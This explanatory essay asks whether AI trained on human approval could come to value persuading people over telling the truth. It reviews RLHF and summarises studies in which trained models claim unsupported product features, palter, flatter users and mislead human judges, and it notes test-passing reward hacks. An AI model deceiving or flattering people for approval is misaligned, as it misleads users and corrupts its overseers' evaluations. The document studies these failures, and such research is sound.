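# Would highly capable AI systems value persuading people over telling the truth?

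## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies use them as assistants, tutors, advisers and shop staff. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reward, which means scoring its answers during training and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Often the score depends on whether a person liked an answer, agreed with it or bought something after reading it. Such a score depends on what people come to believe, which can differ from what is true. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, therefore ask whether highly capable models could come to value changing people's minds for its own sake, and value accuracy only as a means to that, if at all.

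An AI system can convince someone of a claim without knowing whether it is true. Suppose a shopper on a retailer's website wants a phone that works on 5G networks and asks the site's assistant, a language model, whether the cheapest phone on the page has 5G. The assistant can see a table of product data that the shopper can't, but the 5G entry for this phone is blank. The assistant could say that it doesn't know, or it could answer with a confident "yes", which would please the shopper because the cheapest phone would seem to have the feature they want. The "yes" might be correct, but the assistant has no grounds for it. This hypothetical example draws on a simulated marketplace in which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested what models claim about products.

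### How developers make a language model

A model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed it an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This "pretraining" produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues the pattern with more questions about capitals instead of answering.

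Instruction tuning comes next. Developers keep the same prediction objective but train the model on questions followed by good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard method, used roughly ten thousand of these examples, and later methods use about a million.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then teaches the model which answers people prefer. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a second model, the reward model, which outputs a single number for any answer. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

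$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. With the reward model in place, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. In full, training looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(\text{answer})] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

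The second term penalises drift from the model as it was before this stage, and β sets how strong the penalty is. No term in the formula represents truth. Accuracy can raise the score, but only to the extent that the raters could recognise it and cared about it.

The newest stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human raters with a program that checks the outcome. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, an answer of 77 earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Computer code usually has to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method popular in early 2025, used only about 5% as much computing for this stage as for pretraining, but Lambert reports that the computing used after pretraining has since grown dramatically. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability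 increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Training still relies on human preferences as well. DeepSeek's process ends with a round that mixes checked problems with preference-based reward models, since no program can check whether an answer to a nervous shopper was good.

### Where the reward passes through a belief

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for persuading people. The training text includes mistaken beliefs and a lot of sales copy, but it was written before training starts, so the model's outputs can't change what the writers thought. The same is true of the fixed examples used in instruction tuning. Checking a model's arithmetic doesn't reward persuasion either, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In RLHF, however, the rater reads the answer before scoring it, so the answer can change what the rater believes,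 and that belief helps determine the score.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the group behind the marketplace test, expresses this mathematically. A shopper who rates a conversation immediately cannot yet know how the purchase will turn out, so the rating reflects an expected value based on the shopper's beliefs after the conversation. Those beliefs depend partly on what the assistant wrote, which the paper describes as "opening a path to reward hacking".

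The paper's scale gives +1 for buying the cheapest product that meets the requirement, −1 for buying one that fails it, and 0 for buying nothing. In the phone example, suppose 40% of phones with a blank entry have 5G (an invented figure) and the shopper knows this.

| The assistant's answer | Shopper's confidence in 5G | What the shopper does | Value the shopper expects | Real average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
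| "The data don't say" | 40% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 95% | Buys the phone | 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |

If ratings follow the expected value, training will favour the "yes", although it leaves shoppers worse off on average.

Liang and colleagues found much the same thing in practice. They trained small open models on ratings given right after a shopping conversation, and during training the satisfaction ratings rose while the real value of the purchases fell. Another language model played the customer, so that result alone is weak evidence about people. They also ran an online study in which 200 participants chose from a few set questions and read replies generated in advance. People who dealt with the rating-trained model scored it 3.74 out of 5 on average just after the conversation, and 2.65 once the buyers among them had learned whether the product met their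 requirement. For a model whose training feedback came after a simulated outcome, the two averages were 3.69 and 3.71. The models differed in when the feedback came, which is good evidence that the problem arises through the customer's expectations. The setting was narrow, however, and a model can learn to oversell televisions without developing a general interest in what people believe.

While the language model is learning from a reward model, usually no person reads its answers. The reward model scores them by predicting what raters would have preferred. Training therefore directly rewards predicted approval, and the raters' real beliefs influence it through the comparisons they made earlier.

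### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose, and it can happen without a human judge. For example, Lambert's textbook includes a coding exercise with three tests, which check the Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it) at positions 0, 1 and 10. A program that only stored those three answers would pass all three tests but couldn't compute the number at any other position.

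A reward model gives an AI system more to exploit. Lambert describes models that repeat rare tokens because a flaw in the reward model gives those tokens a high score, and others that drift into long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. The two habits look alike on a training chart, but only the second bears on persuasion, because a confident tone scores well when it has convinced the people who supplied the ratings.

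A reward model can stop being a reliable measure if a language model is trained against it for too long. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against only the first. Gains on the first reward model also appeared on the second until about 150,000 training samples, then stopped carrying over. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. A public example came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely flattering to users. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with encouragement. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce such behaviour if they give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being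 accurate.

### Where the worry came from

Researchers described this danger before they had models capable enough to show much of it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued that future systems would choose among many coherent statements according to some selection criterion. A sales system, for example, might pick whatever seems likely to lead to a sale. They argued that if truth is not among the criteria, strong selection will produce damaging falsehoods even without any intention to deceive, and that reinforcement learning on clicks could produce "optimised falsehoods" without the developers noticing. They also proposed standards of truthfulness for AI. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, which drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, Beth Barnes (2021) argued that it is easy to train systems to persuade. She calculated that, at 20 dollars an hour, 100 million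 dollars would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. She added that developers could create a persuasive system without setting out to, because training on naive customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Barnes put the threat at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard failures of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and was unsure whether to count it as a separate problem.

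### What it would mean for a machine to value persuasion

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Jones and Bergen (2024) use the word in a similarly broad way in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive AI. They distinguish rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They count deception as manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. A broad definition is useful because real attempts to persuade tend to mix these methods, and a selective use of true facts can be hard to classify.

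Experimenters usually measure persuasion as belief shift, the change in a listener's confidence in a claim between the start and end of an exchange. The shopper in the table would go from 40% to 95%, which counts as a shift of 55 points whether or not the phone has 5G.

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves something else. Most persuasion by people is instrumental. A salesman wants a customer to believe in a phone because that helps him make the sale and earn his commission. We can tell the two kinds of goal apart by checking whether the agent keeps pursuing the goal when it no longer serves anything else. Once a shopper has paid for a phone and cannot return it, an AI assistant that wanted to persuade the shopper only to make the sale has no further reason to promote the phone's 5G, while one with a terminal goal of changing beliefs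 would carry on. Barnes mentions an instrumental case with higher stakes, in which a system that seeks power uses manipulation as one tool among several.

Here, a machine values a result if it has a stable tendency to choose actions that bring about that kind of result, across different situations and even when it must give something up. This definition doesn't require the machine to have feelings. By this standard, a single unfounded "yes" about a phone is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the same model also chose the most convincing answer over the best-supported one when the subject was a loan, a medicine or an election, and stronger still if it gave up something to do so, such as a higher score for accuracy. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues use a related notion, "effective intent", meaning the outcomes that a system in fact prioritises. They use it to counter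 Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu's argument that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

Jones and Bergen leave that dispute open and look at mechanisms instead. A model may produce persuasive text because its pretraining data contained such text, training rewarded it for persuading, or someone has just instructed it to persuade. The assistant's "yes" could come from any of these. Persuasion that imitates sales copy should fade when the conversation no longer resembles a sale, and the model should stop following an instruction to persuade once it is removed. A tendency to persuade that survives both changes is better evidence that the model values persuasion.

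### Ability, obedience and preference

Discussions of AI and persuasion often conflate three questions: whether AI can persuade people, whether it will persuade them of falsehoods when told to, and whether it would choose persuasion over truth when left to decide. The worry that AI would value persuasion more than truth is about the third question, which evidence about ability or obedience only partly answers. A skilled persuader could still choose to tell the truth, and a model that always chose persuasion over truth could be so bad at it that it convinced hardly anyone.

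Obedience falls mostly under what researchers call misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses the AI to do it. If a retailer orders its assistant to say that every phone has 5G, the retailer is responsible for those claims, and the remedy is rules for retailers or models that refuse such orders. Preference falls under misalignment, in which nobody intends the harm. Jones and Bergen give the example of a system that learns to produce superficially plausible statements instead of truthful ones.

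"Left to choose" is a matter of degree, because every model has had some training and nearly every one works under some instruction. *Machine Bullshit* tests both ends of the range. In the marketplace scenario, the model is told to help customers decide what to buy, with no mention of selling. In another scenario, the model is a car salesperson "trying to sell a red car" that has engine misfires. An unfounded "yes" in the marketplace is harder to blame on the instructions than praise for the red car, which may just be obedience.

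## Lying, indifference to truth and truth-seeking

An unfounded "yes" about a phone could be an honest mistake, a lie or neither. The difference matters because better product data would fix an assistant whose data is faulty, but not one that ignores its data. The table defines the main possibilities and gives an example of each from the phone shop.

| Term | Definition | In the phone shop |
|---|---|---|
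| Error | Asserting something false while believing it | The product data wrongly list 5G, and the assistant repeats this |
| Lying | Asserting what one believes to be false so that the listener will believe it | The data show no 5G, and the assistant answers "yes" |
| Paltering | Misleading someone with statements that are literally true | The data show no 5G, and the assistant replies that the maker is known for its 5G phones |
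| Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering a user to win approval, regardless of accuracy | The shopper is sure the phone has 5G, and the assistant agrees in order to please |
| Indifference to truth | Making claims without regard to whether one believes them | The assistant answers "yes" because shoppers like it, and would do so whatever the data showed |
| Truth-seeking | Forming and revising one's own beliefs by the evidence, even against authority or one's training | The assistant finds a test report that contradicts the data and changes its view |

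More than one of these labels can apply to the same claim, because each describes a different feature of it. Whether a claim is an error depends on the facts, whether it is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and whether it is sycophantic depends on why the speaker makes it. An assistant that believes the phone lacks 5G and agrees with the shopper anyway is both lying and being sycophantic. Truth-seeking describes how someone arrives at beliefs, not what they claim, so a careful truth-seeker could still lie to other people.

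### Frankfurt's bullshitter

The standard account of indifference to truth comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*. He argues that a liar has to think he knows the truth, because he designs his falsehood around it. A bullshitter picks whatever statements suit his purpose, whether or not he thinks he knows the truth, and hides from his audience that their truth is of no central interest to him. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history.

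Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still fake because of how it was made. Bullshit can also be carefully made, and he finds some of the clearest cases in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to get every word right. Checking for accuracy or looking for sloppiness will miss bullshit that is both true and carefully made.

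Frankfurt also compares how much a statement's falsity matters to different speakers. Most people treat it as a reason not to make the statement, though often a weak one, while the bullshitter treats it as no reason either way. Frankfurt contrasts both with the "real" liar described by St Augustine, who sorted lies into eight types. People tell seven of these as a means to something else, and only the eighth, the real liar's type, for the pleasure of deceiving. The real liar has false belief as a terminal goal, so he treats falsity as a reason to make a statement. A machine that valued persuasion for its own sake would instead have changing beliefs as its terminal goal, and changing them with a truth would satisfy that goal as well as changing them with a falsehood.

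Such a machine would be indifferent to truth except as a tool, but a speaker can be indifferent to truth without valuing persuasion. Frankfurt retells a story in which Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein objected that she didn't know how such a dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, he was disgusted that she hadn't cared whether her description was correct. Even if that criticism is fair, she wasn't trying to change anyone's beliefs about dogs. Evidence that a model is indifferent to truth therefore doesn't settle whether it has a goal of shaping people's beliefs.

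In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT and drew a related distinction between "hard" and "soft" bullshit. As Liang and colleagues summarise it in *Machine Bullshit*, hard bullshit intentionally misleads the audience about the speaker's motives, while soft bullshit is indifference to truth with no hidden agenda. The soft kind is easier to find in a language model because it requires only a lack of concern for truth. The worry about persuasion is closer to the hard kind, in which a speaker appears to be informing people while choosing claims for their effect.

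### Honest answers that don't seek the truth

A model can report its beliefs faithfully and still hold them for bad reasons. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post, illustrates this with an imaginary model called LatGPT, which its developers trained on church texts. In 1543, a user asks LatGPT whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post gives three versions of the model's private reasoning before it replies.

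In the dishonest version, the model reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct but that the user is a clergyman who would be angry to hear it, so it replies that heliocentrism is false. In the honest version that isn't truth-seeking, the model concludes that heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope's announcements, and replies accordingly. In the version that is both honest and truth-seeking, the model treats astronomical observations as more reliable than the Pope. It notes that heliocentrism explains past data better and replies that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

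The lie and the sincere deference to the Pope produce exactly the same reply, so the clergyman couldn't tell them apart. A reader of the example can, because it includes the model's private reasoning, which we may take at face value. We can't be so sure with a real model, because, as the post acknowledges, it might consider something without writing it down.

Deferring to an authority can be reasonable, as when someone who can't read an astronomical table relies on people who can. The deferential LatGPT goes wrong because it lets the Pope's position settle a question about planets when there are observations to weigh. A test of honesty would not catch this, because the model believes what it says.

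The post defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs it absorbed in training. This definition doesn't specify when the model should do so, and a model that challenged everything could argue itself out of true beliefs. The post considers adding that the changes must be towards the truth. That would require judging truth by predictive power, fit with some fundamental reality, or survival of attempts at refutation, and the post describes all three as hard to apply in practice outside fields such as mathematics. It therefore lists seven failures of truth-seeking instead, including parroting common wisdom, reasoning towards what the model already believed, and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong.

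They also describe how sycophancy could spread from what a model tells people to what it believes. A model that reasons before replying forms its view partly through that reasoning. If it leans towards the user's opinion at that stage, it may never consider the arguments on the other side. It could then believe the answer it gives, whereas we usually picture a sycophantic model as knowing the right answer and giving another. A LatGPT that started by sparing the clergyman's feelings could end up sincerely agreeing with him, and its answers would then be honest again.

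### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues turned Frankfurt's idea into a number, the Bullshit Index, which compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They estimate the belief by asking the model a neutral multiple-choice question and recording the probability p that it gives to the answer "true". This is its elicited belief. The claim y is 1 if the model asserted the statement to the user and 0 if it denied it. The index is

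$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. It depends on the average belief in the statements the model claimed were true (μ₁) and in those it claimed were false (μ₀), the standard deviation of the beliefs (σₚ), and the share of statements it claimed were true (q).

Suppose a model believes four statements with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The standard deviation is about 0.354. If the model claims that the first two are true and the others false, then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, and r is (0.70 / 0.354) × 0.5, or 0.99.

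| Statements the model claims are true | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those believed at 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Those believed at 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Those believed at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 0.50 | none | undefined | undefined |

A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes gets the same low index as an honest one. This follows Frankfurt's view that liars and honest people both respond to the facts. The sign of r, the correlation between beliefs and claims, distinguishes the two. The index reaches 1 when claims have no linear relation to beliefs.

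The last row shows a weakness in the formula. An assistant that answers "yes" to every question might be the purest case of indifference, but the formula gives no result for it because there are no denied statements to average. There is also no value of y for "I don't know", which is often the honest answer. And if the neutral question measures belief badly, the noise weakens the correlation and makes an honest model look indifferent.

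The index also can't show why a model is indifferent. A model might score 1 because it learned in training that shoppers like good news, because it picks its answers at random, or because its user asked it to argue for randomly assigned positions. The deferential LatGPT could get an excellent score, since it claims exactly what it believes.

### What training for satisfaction did to claims and beliefs

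The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* used the simulated marketplace and two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature. Liang and colleagues made three versions of the cheapest product's data, in which the feature was present, unspecified or absent, giving 3,600 scenarios in total. They chose the cheapest product because customers are happiest when it has the feature they want, so honesty and approval conflict most when it lacks that feature. Another language model then classified the assistant's claim about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain.

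They compared each model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Model | Feature in the product data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| | Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| | Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | Present | 76.5% | 94.5% |
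| | Unknown | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| | Absent | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The figures for absent features are the most troubling, because the assistant had been given the correct answer. But the increase was larger when the feature was unknown. For Llama-3-8b, the odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold when the feature was unknown and about 16-fold when the data ruled it out. This fits Frankfurt's view that bullshit is unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they know nothing about.

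An assistant completely indifferent to the truth would claim the feature equally often in all three conditions. The trained models were not completely indifferent. Llama-3-8b still made the claim 30 percentage points more often when it was true than when the data contradicted it. Liang and colleagues measured the association between data and claims with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Training roughly halved it, from 0.575 to 0.269.

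The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. If training had only convinced the models that most products have the desired feature, and they had kept reporting their beliefs as before, the index would not have risen. Liang and colleagues also plotted how often the models asserted the feature at each level of elicited belief. After training, the models asserted it much more often, especially when their belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that training reduced the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused them about what was true.

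That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a crude measure of belief. The question about belief allowed only "yes" or "no", with no option for "unknown" when an entry was blank. Liang and colleagues themselves warn that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The evidence that models claimed something other than what they believed is strongest where the data ruled the feature out, because there we know what a model that read its data should have believed.

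Training also made the assistant mislead people more often without making flatly false claims. In one scenario, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended one at $302. Afterwards it recommended one at $268 that "may meet your requirement", praised it for being bagless, and didn't mention that its data gave no filter type. As rated by a judging model, this kind of selective or vague statement, called paltering, increased by 57.8%, and unverified claims increased by 55.6%. The average loss to customers associated with paltering also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89 on a scale where a good purchase is worth +1 and a bad one −1, while the loss from unverified claims stayed a little over 0.5.

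The paltering results are less reliable than the counts of positive claims, because people find paltering hard to recognise. When ten people judged each of 30 sample replies, their agreement on paltering was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judging model matched the majority 70% of the time, but it matched in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed.

If the models had learned a general disregard for truth, it should also have appeared outside the marketplace. Liang and colleagues tested the trained Llama-3-8b on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 assistants, such as a financial adviser or a dating coach. Paltering, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric each increased by about 8 to 10%. On political questions the increases were between 4 and 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the marketplace. The behaviour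 carried over to other settings, but much more weakly, so this is modest evidence of a stable tendency that would count as valuing something. The evidence also comes from one research group and from models far less capable than those now in use.

The same study also tested larger models, but examined the effects of prompts instead of training. When a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o-mini to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by more than 26%. This is closer to following instructions than to showing a preference of their own. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also had high Bullshit Index scores on BullshitEval (0.952 and 0.987), but these may have a mundane explanation.

 

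That test covered only scenarios with a known drawback, such as a car's engine misfires, and the "claim" was whether the assistant disclosed it. Because the prompt stated the drawback, a model should have believed it was real almost every time. With so little variation in belief, even a fairly open model could score close to 1 on the index. The correlations printed beside the scores also don't fit the formula, since a correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52, not 0.952.

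### Whether a model has beliefs to disregard

All this assumes that a language model has something like beliefs. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu deny that it does, and define a model's bullshit by its designers' intentions instead. If they are right, an elicited belief is only a number that a program produces in response to a question, so the model has no beliefs to disregard.

Routledge (2025) objects in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that chatbots also lack the motive that bullshit requires. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether his lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting, because he has no ulterior purpose that threatens the truth. Routledge adds that a chatbot can track truth without understanding it, much as a compass helps us find geographic north by responding to a magnetic field. For example, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence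 true.

Liang and colleagues reply with the notions of effective belief, which is how a system internally represents reality, and effective intent. Neither requires an inner life. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked neutrally whether a phone has 5G, and also leaves that phone off a list of 5G phones. Attributing a belief to the model helps us predict what it will do. If it then tells a hopeful shopper "yes", that inconsistency needs explaining, whatever we think about machine minds. The attribution is less useful if the neutral answer changes with the wording of the question. The marketplace study used only one wording, so it supports only a thin notion of belief.

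*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the dispute by attributing the indifference to the reward. It argues that RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, while truth "carries no gradient", so training never pushes the model towards it. This is a fair description of claims that raters can't check, such as the 5G entry before the phone arrives, but it is too strong as a general claim because raters can mark down falsehoods they notice. The paper's account also weakens Routledge's objection about motive, since a reward for satisfying customers can have the same effect as an ulterior motive even if nobody at the company wanted to deceive anyone. His compass is a good comparison for a model fresh from pretraining, but less so for one that developers have adjusted to please its users.

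### Three hard cases

A high Bullshit Index is damning only when the listener expects a sincere answer, as a shopper does from an assistant that offers to help. A barrister argues for whichever side has hired her, so over many cases her claims in court would bear little relation to her private opinions, and her index could be close to 1. But the judge knows she is arguing for a client. Frankfurt discusses something similar in the "bull session", where friends try out opinions about religion or politics and everyone understands that they may not mean them. He distinguishes this from bullshit because nobody pretends to be sincere. The barrister would be pretending if she gave a friend her "honest opinion" of a client with no regard for what she believed.

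A chemistry teacher tells her pupils that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. She knows this is false and wants them to accept it for now, so by a strict definition she is lying, unless she adds that it is a simplification. But she isn't indifferent to truth, because she chose this picture to bring the pupils closer to understanding atoms and would correct it for anyone ready for a better one. A teacher who cared only about being believed might start with the same picture, but would have no reason to replace it while the class still believed it.

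The hardest case is a persuader that uses only true statements because they work best. Suppose an AI shop assistant has learned that customers catch false claims and stop buying. It picks true statements for their effect on sales, and its customers end up with accurate beliefs as a side effect. The assistant makes no errors, tells no lies and doesn't palter. If it also denies what it believes to be false, its Bullshit Index will be near zero. But it still fits Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter if it presents itself as simply informing people, because he allows that a bullshitter may attend to the facts when they help him get away with what he says. Customers lose nothing as long as true statements sell best. The assistant will start to behave differently from an honest one when a false claim would sell better and customers can't catch it.

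## The argument that training could make persuasion a goal

A shop assistant that chose true statements only because they sell phones would have a priority that perhaps nobody at the company intended. The marketplace experiment gave modest evidence that training for satisfaction can push a small model in that direction. A bigger claim is that training could give a highly capable system a lasting goal of changing what people believe. The argument for that claim has five premises. In them, an "evaluator" is the person or model whose judgement of an answer determines the reward.

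1. Much of the reward in training depends on what evaluators believe.
2. Where belief and truth come apart, the reward follows belief.
3. They come apart more often as AI systems outgrow their evaluators.
4. Training can instil a general goal, and not only local habits.
5. That goal would survive further training and greater capability.

If all five premises hold, a highly capable system could end up with a belief-shaping goal, meaning a goal of getting people to believe certain things, whether or not they are true. The first three premises are about what training rewards, and researchers have run experiments on this. They have much less evidence about what kind of system that training produces.

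### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises about reward fit together. Suppose evaluators can check some training questions but not others, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if they accept it and 0 if they don't. One model follows the policy "tell the truth", and a second follows "say what will be accepted". On checkable questions the second model also tells the truth, because evaluators would catch a falsehood, and they accept both models' answers 95% of the time. On uncheckable questions they accept a well-made falsehood 80% of the time and the truth 60% of the time, since the truth may be surprising or full of caveats.

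| Share of uncheckable questions | Score for "tell the truth" | Score for "say what will be accepted" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| 50% | 0.775 | 0.875 |

If evaluators can't check 10% of the questions, for example, the truthful model scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. The gap between the two policies is 0.20 times the share of questions evaluators can't check, so better checking shrinks the gap but eliminates it only when evaluators can check everything.

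A developer who compares the two policies on questions with known answers will find no difference, and for the other questions the developer has no answer key. So the rival policy's higher score would look like an improvement.

The example can't show that real training works this way, because its result depends on the assumption that evaluators accept a good falsehood 80% of the time and the truth 60% of the time. If evaluators accepted the truth more often than the falsehood, the model that says what will be accepted would tell the truth on those questions too.

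### Premise 1: reward that depends on belief

A person who rates an answer can only reward it based on what they believe about it. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks. When Alex answers questions, it earns reward if evaluators believe it answered truthfully. When it gives business advice, its reward depends partly on how promising the ideas sound and partly on how they turn out. Even a concrete measure like sales volume depends on what customers believe when they buy.

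Mathematics and code are a counterexample, because they now supply much of the reward and automatic checks don't reward persuasion. Developers seldom publish the mix of tasks they train on, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the share of tasks that can't be checked automatically is nearer 50% or 10%. In the invented example, lowering that share from 50% to 10% cuts the advantage of saying what will be accepted from 0.10 to 0.02, which other pressures in training could easily outweigh.

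Training models on more tasks that a program can check weakens the incentive to persuade, but this objection has two limits. First, no program can check medical advice, political argument or most of what people mean by judgement, where a persuasive falsehood could do the most harm. Second, training on checkable tasks can't teach a model to prefer being right to having its answers accepted, because both aims earn full marks. A model that solves equations correctly might have learned either one, so its success doesn't show how it will behave where the incentive to persuade remains.

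### Premise 2: what raters reward when they are wrong

When the reward is a rating, this premise is close to true by definition, since raters who mistake a false answer for a true one will reward it. The argument still needs evidence of how often raters favour a persuasive falsehood, and whether training exploits it when they do.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for an incentive to agree with users, using human preference data collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these comparisons. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's views, and this was consistently one of the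 most predictive features. But they also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance that they preferred an answer by more than about 6%.

A second experiment by the same group used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that corrected the user with answers that convincingly agreed. To imitate a very capable flatterer, the group picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers without internet access tended to prefer a correction that explained the mistake, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The group also tested the preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It rated agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, and even on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher only 45% of the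 time.

These figures support the premise less strongly than the invented example does. A well-explained truth usually scored higher than agreement with the user, though the split was nearly even on the hardest misconceptions. Agreement was strongly favored only when the truth came with no explanation. Optimizing for such a preference model's scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, some forms of sycophancy decreased.

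Later work has narrowed the claim further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same Anthropic data and two other collections, using a grader that took account of whether the user's claim was valid. On average, preferred answers validated the user somewhat more than the alternatives did, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The paper concludes that such data can contain "localized agreement pressure", which varies with the topic, the user's openness and the instructions to raters.

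This is a good objection to the idea that raters reward flattery everywhere. It is a weaker objection to the premise, which concerns only the cases where raters are wrong, because an average over many ordinary conversations can hide those cases. But it does matter for what a model would learn. If the pressure varies by topic, the model would naturally learn to agree with certain users about certain things, which is much narrower than a general interest in what people believe.

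#### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human judges directly. In their reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In their programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

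For the reading task, the group trained two reward models on human judgements, one using general chatbot ratings and the other using judgements of the task itself. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the answer key. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly rely on a few simple tests. The table gives the results, with approval in percentage points.

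| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case while correctness barely changed. When the reward came from judgements of the reading task, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. They were still making an effort. Judges on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

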